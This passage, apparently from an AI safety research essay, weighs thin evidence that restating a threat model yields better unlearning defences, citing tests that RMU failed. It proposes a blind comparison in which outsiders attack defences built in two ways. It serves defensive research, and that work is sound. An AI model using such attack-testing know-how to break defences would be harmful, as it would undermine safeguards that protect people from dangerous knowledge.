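Evidence that restating a threat model improves results is thin. The case for it rests on arguments and frameworks, none of which includes an experiment comparing research done with and without a restated threat model. The history of unlearning provides some indirect support. Deeb and Roger replaced the privacy criterion with a test that RMU failed, and when Xiao and colleagues later ran the same kind of test, the best combination of methods they tried did much better. The better test may have led researchers to better methods, but techniques had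 also improved in the meantime, and nobody knows what the same researchers would have built with the old test.

A fairer test would give two groups the same model, the same dangerous subject and the same computing budget. One group would build a defence to do well on an existing benchmark, and the other would build one from a written threat model for the intended use. Outsiders would then attack both defences without knowing which was which. If both broke equally fast, that would favour the view that the problem is simply hard. If the second took much longer to break, the inherited assumptions would deserve more of the blame.
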